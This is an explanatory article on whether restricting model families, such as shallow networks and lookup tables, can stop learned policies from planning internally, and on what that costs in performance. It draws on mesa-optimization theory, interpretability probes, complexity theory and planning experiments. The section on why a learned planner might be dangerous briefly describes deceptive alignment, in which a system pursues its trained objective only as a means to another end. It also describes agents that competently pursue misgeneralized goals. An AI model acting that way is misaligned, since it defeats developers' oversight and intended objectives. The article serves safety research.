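# Restricting model families so that learned policies do not plan, and what this costs in performance

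## What planning inside a learned policy is, and why some want to exclude it

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. In most modern systems, a training procedure rather than a programmer produces this rule, by repeatedly scoring a neural network's behaviour and adjusting its numerical parameters to raise the score. Developers choose how behaviour is scored and the general structure of the network, but not the method the trained network uses to select actions. That method may be planning, which means working out what would follow from several possible actions and taking the one with the best result.

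Some AI safety researchers regard planning that nobody programmed as a hazard. One remedy is to choose a model family (the set of functions that training can choose from, also known as the hypothesis class) that contains no planners, or only weak ones. A table of stored answers cannot look ahead at all, and a network with few layers and no memory can do so only to a limited extent. But planning is often useful, so a family without planners may also contain no policy that performs the task well.

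### One maze, three policies

As an example, a robot moves through a maze on a grid. At each step, its network receives an image of the whole maze, marked with the robot's position and heading, and outputs one of four moves. Each step takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the network from input to output. The designers choose the model family before training by deciding how many layers the network has, how large they are, and whether any information carries over from one step to the next.

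Suppose a network that steers a robot is trained on a single maze. The network could memorise the turns, square by square. It could also learn a heuristic, a rule fixed during training that picks an action without working out its consequences at run time. One such rule is to keep a wall on the right-hand side, which gets the robot out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, though often after many dead ends. Or the network could search. It would mark the squares one move away, then the squares two moves away, and so on until it reached the exit, then trace the path back and output the first move.

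These policies may score almost the same on the training maze. If we then block one corridor and open another, the policy that memorised its turns runs the robot into the new wall. The wall-follower still gets out eventually, and the searcher takes the new shortest route on its first attempt.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason why a policy trained on only one maze might learn a general path-finding procedure instead of memorising the route. If the maze is long and complicated, the list of turns takes a lot of information to write down, whereas the general procedure is short. A training process that favours compact solutions could therefore arrive at a procedure that solves every maze.

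### Where planning begins and ends

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning (training by reward) require an explicit world model, a component that predicts what the environment will do. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) dropped that requirement in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* to study a network without such a component. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. Internal planning is this same activity inside the network. The searching robot plans internally, but the wall-follower does not, because its computation does not involve future actions.

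Explicit search, by contrast, is a planning procedure that programmers write and run outside the network, like the tree search in a chess engine. Hubinger and colleagues use the broader term mesa-optimizer for a learned model that is itself an optimizer, which they define as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. An internal planner is roughly a mesa-optimizer that searches over plans. It qualifies because of the algorithm it runs, regardless of how it behaves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle very reliably but is not an optimizer.

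Some researchers define planning by behaviour rather than mechanism. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) ask whether a definition should rule out a deep network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and they preferred to measure planning by behaviour. But someone who wants to exclude planning by choosing a model family has to define it by mechanism, because that is what the choice restricts. Work on language models often uses an even weaker definition. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) count it as planning when a model represents a later word, such as a coming rhyme, and that representation influences the words leading up to it. Their definition does not require the model to compare possible endings.

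The hard cases lie between the wall-follower and the searcher. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, gives the example of a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The player probably runs no tree search and relies instead on a feel for the position, developed through years of slow calculation. The essay predicts that networks of fixed depth will work in roughly this way. A network with *n* layers that used each layer for one step of tree search would get only *n* steps, and would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for rules of thumb. The essay also predicts mixtures that include a little heavily pruned look-ahead, and says that no sharp cut-off separates networks that optimize from networks that don't.

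By the working definition, the one-second grandmaster is not planning if there is no look-ahead in that second. For the mixtures, the definition gives only a degree of planning, roughly how many alternatives the network compares and how far ahead. A restriction on the model family is therefore better judged by how much planning it allows than by whether it allows any. A restriction at run time also doesn't remove the results of search done during training, which remain in the policy as habits.

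### Evidence that a policy plans

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. Guez and colleagues name three signs of planning: the agent copes with new situations drawn from a huge space of possibilities, it learns from comparatively little data, and it does better when it gets extra computing time before it has to act. Their network, which played the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban among other games, showed all three. Bush and colleagues object that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The wall-follower, for example, copes with endless new mazes without planning. A gain from extra computing time is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the network continues some useful computation, which need not be a comparison of plans. Success on a task that seems to require foresight is weaker evidence still. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that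 the small open model Gemma-2-2B solved a rhyming task by improvising, although earlier researchers had found evidence of planning in Anthropic's model Claude on the same task.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a given piece of information, such as the square the robot will enter five moves from now, from the network's internal activations. Since a probe can learn to work out the answer for itself, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw observation and compared the two. If the activations yield much better predictions, the network has probably computed the information. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, probed three families of language models as they wrote rhyming couplets. In the larger models, the probes could predict the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line had begun. When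 Ma and Rui overwrote the activations at that spot, the rhyme changed in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break may have been only an incidental copy made by the attention mechanism. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because the researcher may have guessed the wrong concept, or the network may encode the right one in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

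The remaining test is causal intervention, which means changing an internal activation and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues pushed their agent's activations towards a longer route that it would normally avoid, and it usually took that route. Pushes in directions taken from untrained probes worked far less often. This is the strongest of the available tests, but it shows only that a representation of the future steers action. It does not show that the network compared that future with another one, so evaluation, the middle condition of the definition, needs its own evidence. Bush and colleagues' evidence for evaluation was mostly examples in which the decoded plan visibly changed before the agent moved.

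An intervention that changes a model's output may also not have located a plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested several open language models and found that the position where inserting a rhyme worked best, close to the output, was also the best place to insert almost anything else. Intervening at the line break, where a plan would be expected, had no effect on the rhyme. Prompted by reviewers, the authors described planning as "not recovered" rather than "refuted", since these models might hold plans that the tools cannot detect.

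That caution matters to anyone who wants a system that doesn't plan. Experiments of these kinds can support the claim that a network plans, but they cannot establish that it doesn't, because a failed search for a plan always has other explanations. An argument from the model family would not require searching the network for a plan. If no function in the family can plan, the trained policy doesn't plan either, even if its parameters are hard to interpret.

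### Why a learned planner might be dangerous

The case for excluding planning comes mainly from Hubinger and colleagues. Training selects a network by its outputs. If the selected network is an optimizer, it has its own objective, called the mesa-objective, which training does not test directly. We know only that pursuing this objective scored well in the situations in the training set.

They again use a maze as an example. An agent earns reward for reaching a door, and in training every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore lead to the same moves, so the data don't favour either goal. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go straight to the red objects. They worry that it would do so competently, planning efficient routes to the wrong place and adapting them when something blocks the way, whereas an agent that had merely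 failed to generalize would wander aimlessly. They also raise the possibility of extreme actions that no programmer foresaw, and of deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues the trained objective only as a means to some other end.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* offers theoretical considerations and no experiments. It says that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and it acknowledges in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. It also observes that if developers could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers, they might not have to align them, which is the hope behind restricting the model family.

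### What favours run-time optimization, and what it is worth

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several conditions that make a mesa-optimizer more likely. One is the model family's capacity, meaning the range of algorithms it contains. Another is statefulness, because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to complete a search than one that must finish within a single pass. A third is the diversity of the task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would not improve a policy there, but chess and Go produce positions that nobody has seen before.

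The lookup table, at the far end of the scale, learns the correct output for every input independently. Hubinger and colleagues say that such a model will never be a mesa-optimizer. At run time it only finds the row and reads out the entry, with no intermediate steps in which it could represent or score alternatives. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues make the same argument in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, posted on an online forum, where one commenter pointed out that a large enough table could still encode the optimal policy for chess. Commenters also noted that a table has a large capacity for storage but almost none for carrying out procedures. Planning depends only on the capacity for procedures.

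Making a model smaller does not necessarily make it safer. Hubinger and colleagues note that a tight limit on size pushes training towards compressed policies, and a search procedure is a compressed policy. A limit on computing steps pushes training away from search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* illustrates this with bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Bogosort may be the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be useful under any time limit. Ordinary deep learning uses a fixed number of serial steps and a great many parameters, and the essay argues that the best policy under these conditions could well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

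How much would it cost to go without run-time optimization? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let an environment consist of *N* different instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training has a total optimization power *P*, in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend *f(x)* of this on building a learned algorithm that performs *x* bits of optimization for itself at run time. It spreads what is left over all the instances as ready-made heuristics. The run-time effort doesn't have to be spread, since the learned algorithm points all of it at whichever instance is in front of it. Training then picks

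x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x, subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0.

The paper leaves *f* unspecified, so this example uses the illustrative values *P* = 1000 and *f(x)* = *x*². The slope of the total is 1 − 2*x*/*N*, which is zero at *x* = *N*/2. With 20 instances, *x** = 10 and the total is (1000 − 100)/20 + 10 = 55 bits per instance. A model family that forces *x* to 0 gets 1000/20 = 50. With 100 instances, the formula gives *x* = 50, but that would require 2,500 bits and only 1,000 are available in training, so the constraint binds at *x* = √1000 ≈ 31.6. All 1,000 bits then go into the run-time optimizer, and the total is about 31.6 bits per instance, compared with 10 when *x* is forced to 0. The table adds a partial restriction that allows up to 5 bits of run-time optimization.

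| Bits of optimization per instance | x forced to 0 | x at most 5 | x unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 20 | 50 | 53.75 | 55 |
| N = 100 | 10 | 14.75 | about 31.6 |

Banning planning reduces the total by about a tenth in the narrow environment and about two thirds in the diverse one. The partial restriction keeps three quarters of the benefit of planning in the narrow environment, but less than a quarter in the diverse one.

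These figures depend most on the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. If one heuristic serves fifty instances, training has to find it only once, and the effective *N* is far smaller than fifty. A commenter on the forum version gave the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that handled many tasks with the same way of predicting text. The model also assumes that *f* does not depend on *N*, which the paper describes as only approximately true, and it treats a bit used in training as equal in value to a bit used at run time. The results also depend on the shape of *f*. If any search requires a fixed 200 bits to begin with, the best searching policy gets 45 bits with 20 instances, compared with 50 for plain heuristics, though search still does much better with 100 instances. Finally, the model assumes that training finds the best *x*, but gradient descent moves by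 small improvements and may never reach a search procedure that helps only once most of its parts are in place.

Commenters disagreed from the start about whether policies that do not plan perform worse outside the toy model. One held that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance, given enough capacity and training. Another offered a game as a counterexample. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn a standard scrambling function (SHA-256) replaces the string with random-looking characters. After ten turns, the first binary digit decides the winner. A program that searches can easily try all 1,024 possible games, but a heuristic has no pattern to use. The first commenter agreed, restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, and admitted not knowing how to define them. Settling the question requires measuring trained systems on each task.

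### Three strategies, and a harm that escapes them

Developers who worry about learned planners can try to make planning impossible by choosing a family with too little memory, depth or expressive power for it, which caps *x* in the toy model. They can instead keep the family and remove the advantage of planning, so that training does not select for it. Penalties on computing time raise *f(x)*, narrower tasks lower *N*, and a planner that programmers build in does work that the network would otherwise have to learn. This second approach gives weaker assurance, because the family still contains planners and the argument depends on which policies training will select.

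Alternatively, they can accept planning but move it to where people can read it, most obviously a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes for itself before it answers. Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the plan is part of the hidden activations and explicit when it is part of the model's output. Making planning explicit keeps most of its benefit, but the strategy works only if the model does little implicit planning as well, and ensuring that requires a separate restriction.

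All of these strategies would allow a policy that causes harm by following fixed rules. The forum essay *malign generalization without internal search* describes a lunar lander trained on landing pads that are always red. The lander learns a few rules of the type "if red is to the left, fire the thrusters like this". If the pad is then painted blue and a crater red, the lander steers competently into the crater. It does not search or represent an objective, so a ban on planners would not exclude it. A penalty on computing time would, if anything, favour it, and a chain of thought would contain no plan.

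Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that small examples like this exist, but that a system would still need optimization to get capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". The essay's author had tried to address this point by imagining a large collection of powerful subroutines under the same kind of if-then rules. The example given of a powerful subroutine was finding the fastest route to Paris, which another commenter pointed out is a search. The author answered that this search is not the part that goes wrong. That is fair, but it leaves open whether heuristics with no search anywhere could cause large-scale damage. If they can, excluding planners removes only some of the danger, and giving up performance to exclude them brings a correspondingly smaller safety benefit.

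## What limits on depth and size rule out in theory

The performance lost by banning planners depends on how much computation planning requires and whether a restricted network can perform it. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware needed to solve them, partly settles this before any network is trained. Its results apply to every function in a model family.

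### Circuits, depth and size

The theory treats a network as a circuit. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) defines a Boolean circuit as a loop-free diagram of gates, each of which computes the AND, OR or NOT of its inputs. The circuit's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate takes one unit of time and runs as soon as its inputs arrive, depth is the time the circuit takes and size is the amount of hardware.

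A neuron behaves much like a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. Neurons in the same layer work side by side, and none of them can use another's result. A calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before must therefore spread over successive layers. A network with 30 layers has room for a chain of about 30 such steps, times a small constant for the gates inside each layer. Extra width adds more steps in parallel but doesn't lengthen the chain. This chain length is the network's serial depth. (Counting only the stretches that pass through no humanly readable step gives opaque serial depth, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, apply to language models.)

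A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*. The family has constant depth if the depth stays the same as *n* grows, and polynomial size if the size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The discussion below uses four classes of problem, each of which contains the ones listed above it.

| Class | Problems in it | Example from planning |
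|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size | Looking a fixed number of moves ahead |
| NC | Solvable by circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of *n* | The shortest route through a maze, given a full map |
| P | Solvable by an ordinary computer, working step by step, in polynomial time | The best policy when moves have chance results, given a full list of states |
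| PSPACE | Solvable by an ordinary computer with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Sokoban, and planning from a compact set of rules |

Today's language models use the transformer architecture. An idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose internal numbers have limited precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. A complete problem is therefore as hard as any other problem in its class. If a smaller class contained it, the two classes would be the same.

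### Where planning falls

The standard model of a planning task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state for each action, and a reward. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies the case in which the input lists all of this in full. It shows that finding the best policy takes polynomial time but is P-complete, so most likely no highly parallel method solves the problem. This holds for tasks with a fixed number of steps and for endless tasks scored by discounted reward or average cost. When each action has only one possible result, parallel computation solves all three versions very fast. When the agent sees only part of the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

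Real planning tasks usually come as a compact set of rules rather than a full list of states. STRIPS, a classic planning language, describes the world by a set of facts that are true or false, and each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Thirty such facts give about a billion possible states. Deciding whether a plan exists from such a description is PSPACE-complete. The task is the same as with a full list of states, but the description is exponentially shorter, and the theory measures effort relative to the description's length.

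Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete as well. He showed how to lay out walls and boxes so that the pusher's moves imitate a computer with a finite memory tape, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when that computer accepts its input. Such a computer can run for a number of steps exponential in the length of its tape, so even the shortest solutions to some of these puzzles are exponentially long. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues classified many more variants of these problems by policy type and form of description. Their results range from highly parallelisable classes up to exponential space.

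These classifications concern whether a good enough plan exists, whereas a policy only has to output the next move, which can be much easier. Feng and Zhong construct environments in which a constant-depth circuit without threshold gates computes the best move, although computing how much reward the agent will collect is P-complete. But finding the next move is not always easier. Suppose an agent's first move commits it to one of two planning problems, designed so that exactly one has a solution. Such pairs exist for every PSPACE-complete planning problem. An agent that always chooses correctly has in effect decided which problem is solvable.

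### What is proved, and what is only believed

Most computer scientists believe that every class in the table is strictly larger than the one above it, but they have proved little of this. Nobody has shown that P contains a problem outside NC, or even outside TC⁰. It is therefore only a conjecture that no network of small depth and polynomial size can solve every Markov decision problem given in full.

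The conclusion is firmer for Sokoban because the space hierarchy theorem, a textbook result, implies that PSPACE is larger than NC. No single recipe that produces a network of polynomial size and constant or logarithmic depth for each puzzle size can yield networks that correctly decide which Sokoban puzzles have solutions. This rules out one transformer with fixed weights applied to puzzles of every size. The question remains open for separate networks trained from scratch for each size, since their weights need not be related. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that, for some very compact problem descriptions, no algorithm can compute the best policy in polynomial time, and this result also requires no conjecture.

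All these statements describe how resources grow with the size of the problem. At any fixed size, a lookup table is a circuit of small constant depth, with one gate to recognise each possible input and another level to combine the answers. Limiting depth alone therefore rules out no policy on a board of fixed size, such as the ordinary chessboard. A theorem about growing boards also does not show whether a 30-layer network fails at ten boxes or at ten thousand.

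The theorems also concern the hardest instances. A network that cannot solve every Sokoban puzzle may still look several moves ahead in most of the puzzles people set. The theory excludes only perfect planners from a shallow family, and a developer who worries about learned planners has reason to worry about imperfect ones too.

PSPACE-completeness is also little help in estimating how much performance a policy loses by not planning, because it limits planners equally. If P differs from PSPACE, as nearly everyone believes, no polynomial-time program solves every Sokoban puzzle, whether it searches or not. A ban on planning reduces performance most on problems that a step-by-step planner can solve efficiently and a shallow network cannot, and the P-complete problems are the natural candidates.

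### Sixty-four steps in six rounds

It is tempting to assume that a network with few layers can plan only a few moves ahead. The maze robot shows why this is wrong. Suppose the maze has 100 squares, and let *A* be a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. The entry *A*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the robot can get from square *i* to square *j* in at most one move, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call this an adjacency matrix (here with 1s on the diagonal, because the robot may stay where it is). Now compute

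A²(i, j) = OR over all k of [A(i, k) AND A(k, j)].

The new entry is 1 if you can get from *i* to some square *k* in at most one move, and from *k* to *j* in at most one more, so *A*² records every trip of at most two moves. Squaring *A*² in the same way gives every trip of at most four moves. Each further round doubles the limit, so six rounds cover trips of up to 64 moves. Each round takes one level of AND gates and one level of OR gates, for a total of 12 levels.

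To choose a move, the robot needs the lengths of the routes, which the circuit can compute by storing distances in place of 0s and 1s, adding where it used AND, and taking the minimum where it used OR. After six rounds it has the length of every shortest route of up to 64 moves, and the robot steps to the neighbouring square closest to the exit. This counts as planning, because the circuit compares all the routes and the comparison decides the move. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* estimates that *n* layers allow only *n* steps of search, but that applies to a search that advances one move per layer. Squaring joins routes that the circuit has already computed, so the maximum route length doubles with each round.

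Squaring makes the circuit roughly a tenth as deep, counted in rounds, but nearly a thousand times as large. A search that spreads outward from the exit one move at a time needs 64 rounds of about 100 gates each, one per square, or 6,400 gates in all. Squaring uses a million AND gates and 10,000 OR gates per round, or about six million gates in all.

Squaring works because the best way from the halfway square to the exit doesn't depend on how the robot got there, so the circuit can compute all the first and second halves at the same time. The deterministic problems of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis parallelise for the same reason. If the robot sometimes slips, the second half of a plan has to cover every square where it might land, and the best choice in the first half depends on the values of all those squares. Nobody has found a way to join such halves in a few rounds, and P-completeness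 suggests that there is none.

In Sokoban, the obstacle is the number of states. A room with 100 free squares and ten identical boxes allows about 1.7 × 10¹³ box arrangements, each leaving 90 squares for the pusher, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ positions in total. Squaring the reachability matrix 51 times would find a solution of any length, and modern networks are easily deep enough for that, but the matrix would have more than 10³⁰ entries. In general, a puzzle described by *N* true-or-false facts has up to 2^N states, so squaring needs about *N* rounds and a table of 4^N entries. A network of realistic width cannot hold such a table. It must build up promising sequences of moves over many serial steps, use structure in the puzzle that makes most states irrelevant, or rely on rules of thumb.

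### The same trade in transformers

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that a transformer can use the squaring procedure to decide whether a graph with *n* vertices has a path from one given vertex to another. The design has 17 preparatory layers, a block of two layers that runs log₂ *n* times (rounded up), and one final layer. In the repeated block, one layer computes for every triple (*i*, *k*, *j*) whether short paths lead from *i* to *k* and from *k* to *j*, and the other checks for every pair (*i*, *j*) whether any *k* qualifies.

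A standard transformer can do the same without repeating layers if it has enough of them. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for any graph of up to 128 vertices, and that 80 layers, the depth of a large Llama model, are enough for up to 2.1 billion. They call the 80-layer limit practically unbounded, but that is true only of depth, because the construction also needs *n*³ blank input tokens as working space for a graph of *n* vertices. That is about two million tokens for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

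Width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as any polynomial in the input length. If path-finding lies outside TC⁰, as most researchers believe, the width of a fixed-depth transformer must grow faster than polynomially to solve it at every size. Writing out intermediate steps also lengthens a transformer's serial computation, but a logarithmic number of steps doesn't take it beyond TC⁰. Unless NC equals P, transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve P-complete problems, which include Markov decision problems with random transitions.

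An existence proof doesn't establish that training will find the construction, so Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers. In their test task, the network receives a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and must output the combined result after each one. A planner does something similar when it works out where a sequence of moves leads, though the task itself is not planning. They measured the longest sequence on which the best network of each shape kept at least 95% accuracy. With width fixed at 512 and depth between six and 24 layers, doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. With depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven positions. Their fitted lines put the limit for a 24-layer network at about 310 positions. A six-layer network would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to match it, although this extrapolates far beyond the largest width they trained,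 1,024.

### Which planning problems have small policies

Worst-case theorems cover every instance of a problem, but many planning domains have regularities that a compact policy can use. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) examines which of these regularities relational networks, such as transformers and graph neural networks, can use. A relational network represents objects and the relations between them, so the same weights work for any number of objects. Its depth is the number of layers, and its breadth is the largest number of objects that a single stored relation can connect.

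Their constructions work backwards from the goal. In Blocks World, where a robot hand stacks and unstacks blocks, suppose the goal is to clear the top of block B and block A sits on it. The last action must be to lift A. Before that, A must be clear, and then the hand must be free while A stays clear. Each of these conditions becomes a new goal. The size of the network depends on how many conditions it must keep true while it works on the next one. Blocks World needs only one, however many blocks there are. Mao and colleagues prove that whenever this number is constant, a network of constant breadth can find the plan, with depth proportional to the plan's length. If a simple rule also identifies the right backward step without search, the depth can shrink to roughly the logarithm of the plan's length.

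This gives three levels of difficulty. For Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, a network of constant depth and breadth is enough for any number of balls. For Blocks World and for Logistics, which involves moving packages between cities, constant breadth is enough but the depth grows with the number of objects. For Sokoban, the breadth also grows, because the boxes share the same free space and progress with one can undo progress with another. These are upper bounds from particular constructions, so a smaller network might be enough.

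Mao and colleagues then trained small networks on problems with about ten objects and tested them on larger ones. In Assembly3, the network must pick three matching objects in order, which requires two steps of backward reasoning. For networks whose depth grows with the number of objects *n*, they chose the depth formula by hand.

| Task and measure | Layers | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
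| Assembly3, success rate | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3, success rate | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, success rate | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success rate | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks World, average moves | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks World, average moves | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

In Logistics, the shallow network fails on most of the large maps. In Blocks World it always reaches the goal, but with 50 blocks it takes more than four times as many moves as the deeper network. A Blocks World policy can keep putting clear blocks on the table until the right one is free, which requires no foresight. The same restriction can therefore make a policy fail on most problems in one domain but only take more moves in another, depending on whether the domain has a crude heuristic that always reaches the goal eventually.

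The Logistics networks needed depth proportional to the length of the route, whereas the depth of Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer grows only with the logarithm of that length. The difference comes from breadth, because the trained networks stored relations between pairs of objects, while the doubling step that keeps the transformer shallow needs room for every triple.

### Storing the answers instead

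A designer who forbids planning at run time could still store the results of planning in the policy, but that policy may have to be very large. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed an environment with simple rules whose best policy is enormous. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written here in binary. Action 0 shifts all the digits one place to the left and drops the first. Action 1 does the same and, apart from carries, also flips the digit that lands in place *H*. The agent earns a reward when the first digit is 1 and receives a small penalty for taking action 1. A flipped digit can therefore earn a reward only *H* − 1 steps later, when it reaches the first place.

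The best policy is to take action 1 whenever digit *H* + 1 is 0. That digit alternates as the state goes from 0 to 1, so the policy switches between actions across 2^(H+1) intervals. With *H* = 20 that is about two million intervals, while the rule for each action's effect has at most three straight-line pieces. A network with a single hidden layer of *d* neurons can represent at most *d* + 1 pieces. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces exponential in *H*, so no network of constant depth and polynomial width can represent such a policy. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture about complexity classes. Looking *k* steps ahead at run time with a learned model of the dynamics reduces the number of pieces the network must store by a factor of 2^k.

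The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best policy only has to read one binary digit. A circuit that received the digits as separate inputs would need a single gate. The exponential growth in size arises because the network receives the state as one real number and has to extract a distant digit using straight-line pieces. A network with about *H* layers could in principle do this by repeated doubling. However, Dong and colleagues tried a deep design that imitates the planning computation and found it hard to train.

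Environments with simple rules but complex best policies also arise when the rules are generated at random. Of 1,000 random environments whose rules had at most four pieces, 8.6% had a best policy with more than 100 pieces. When the rules were made to fluctuate more, 68.7% had a best policy with more than 1,000. In one of these environments, a standard learning method using a network with 16,384 hidden neurons never came close to the best reward, even after a million episodes. Adding three steps of look-ahead brought it near the optimum.

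Dong and colleagues, however, found no realistic task where a sufficiently large network fell short of the best known performance. They tried simulated humanoids, a robot hand turning a cube and several robot-arm benchmarks. On these tasks, planning made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. They add that a policy can also be far simpler than the environment's dynamics, if most of the environment's complicated behaviour has no effect on the reward.

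Feng and Zhong build environments around 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a long logical formula comes out true. For example, an agent might set one variable per step and earn a reward at the end if the formula is true. A circuit of constant depth can compute the effect of any action. But choosing a good first move requires knowing which choice still leaves a way to satisfy the rest of the formula, and finding the best policy is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Networks with a constant number of layers and polynomial width cannot represent that policy, provided that TC⁰ doesn't contain all such problems, which nobody has proved. An efficient planner would fail here too, so the result shows that the best policy can require a larger network than the rules do, but it doesn't distinguish planners from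 other policies.

### Does general competence require a world model?

If the rules of an environment are compact and the best policy is not, a capable agent might have to store the rules. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They consider an agent that receives a goal along with the history so far. A goal can require several sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. It can also allow alternatives, any of which counts as success. The agent is competent up to depth *n* with failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth at most *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that its rules do not change.

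From the choices of such an agent, Richens and colleagues can recover the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of their estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.5 and a flawless agent, the error bound is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate at depth 51, the bound rises to about 0.14.

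The method offers the agent bets. Suppose the maze robot has to cross a slippery square where a forward move succeeds 70% of the time. It can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then succeed in at most *k* of 50 attempts on that square, or turn right first and then succeed in more than *k*. A competent robot turns right when *k* is well below 35 and left when *k* is well above it. Dividing the value of *k* at which its choice switches by 50 gives an estimate of the 70% success rate. Repeating this for other squares and moves yields a full model of how the environment responds to actions.

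Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its first action must achieve immediately, its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Such a myopic agent therefore doesn't need a world model, though it may have one. But a designer who restricts the model family so that it cannot encode the environment's dynamics also rules out any agent that pursues arbitrary multi-step goals well.

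The theorem requires competence on every goal, which real agents do not have. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents that failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the average error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. For randomising agents, the failure rate must be below one half. The paper also shows that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough.

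An agent can have a world model in this sense without planning, as Richens and colleagues stress. Their proof concerns what an observer can infer from the agent's choices, however the agent produces them. A lookup table with the right entry for every history and goal would pass the test. An observer could extract the same probabilities from it, but the observer would do all the computing, and the table would never compute the consequences of an action.

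Such a table would be impossibly large because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a compact network has to compute most of its answers when it receives a goal. It could do this by planning with the encoded dynamics. But similar goals may share a rule of thumb, as the goals of clearing blocks did in Blocks World, and the theorem doesn't determine how much of an agent's competence could come from such rules.

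## Lookup tables, linear rules, decision trees and short programs

Experiments can partly show how well rules of thumb perform. Since 2017, researchers have trained policies from families so simple that a person can write out every step a policy takes to make a decision. Most of these researchers wanted policies that people could read or verify and were not trying to prevent planning, but their results also indicate how much performance would be lost under the strictest ban on planning.

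### What fits into one decision

A lookup table only retrieves stored actions, so it cannot plan, however large it is. One row per state is practical for a robot in a maze of 100 squares, but the Sokoban room in the previous section would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ rows. Training would also have to fill in each row separately, because a plain table does not generalize between similar states.

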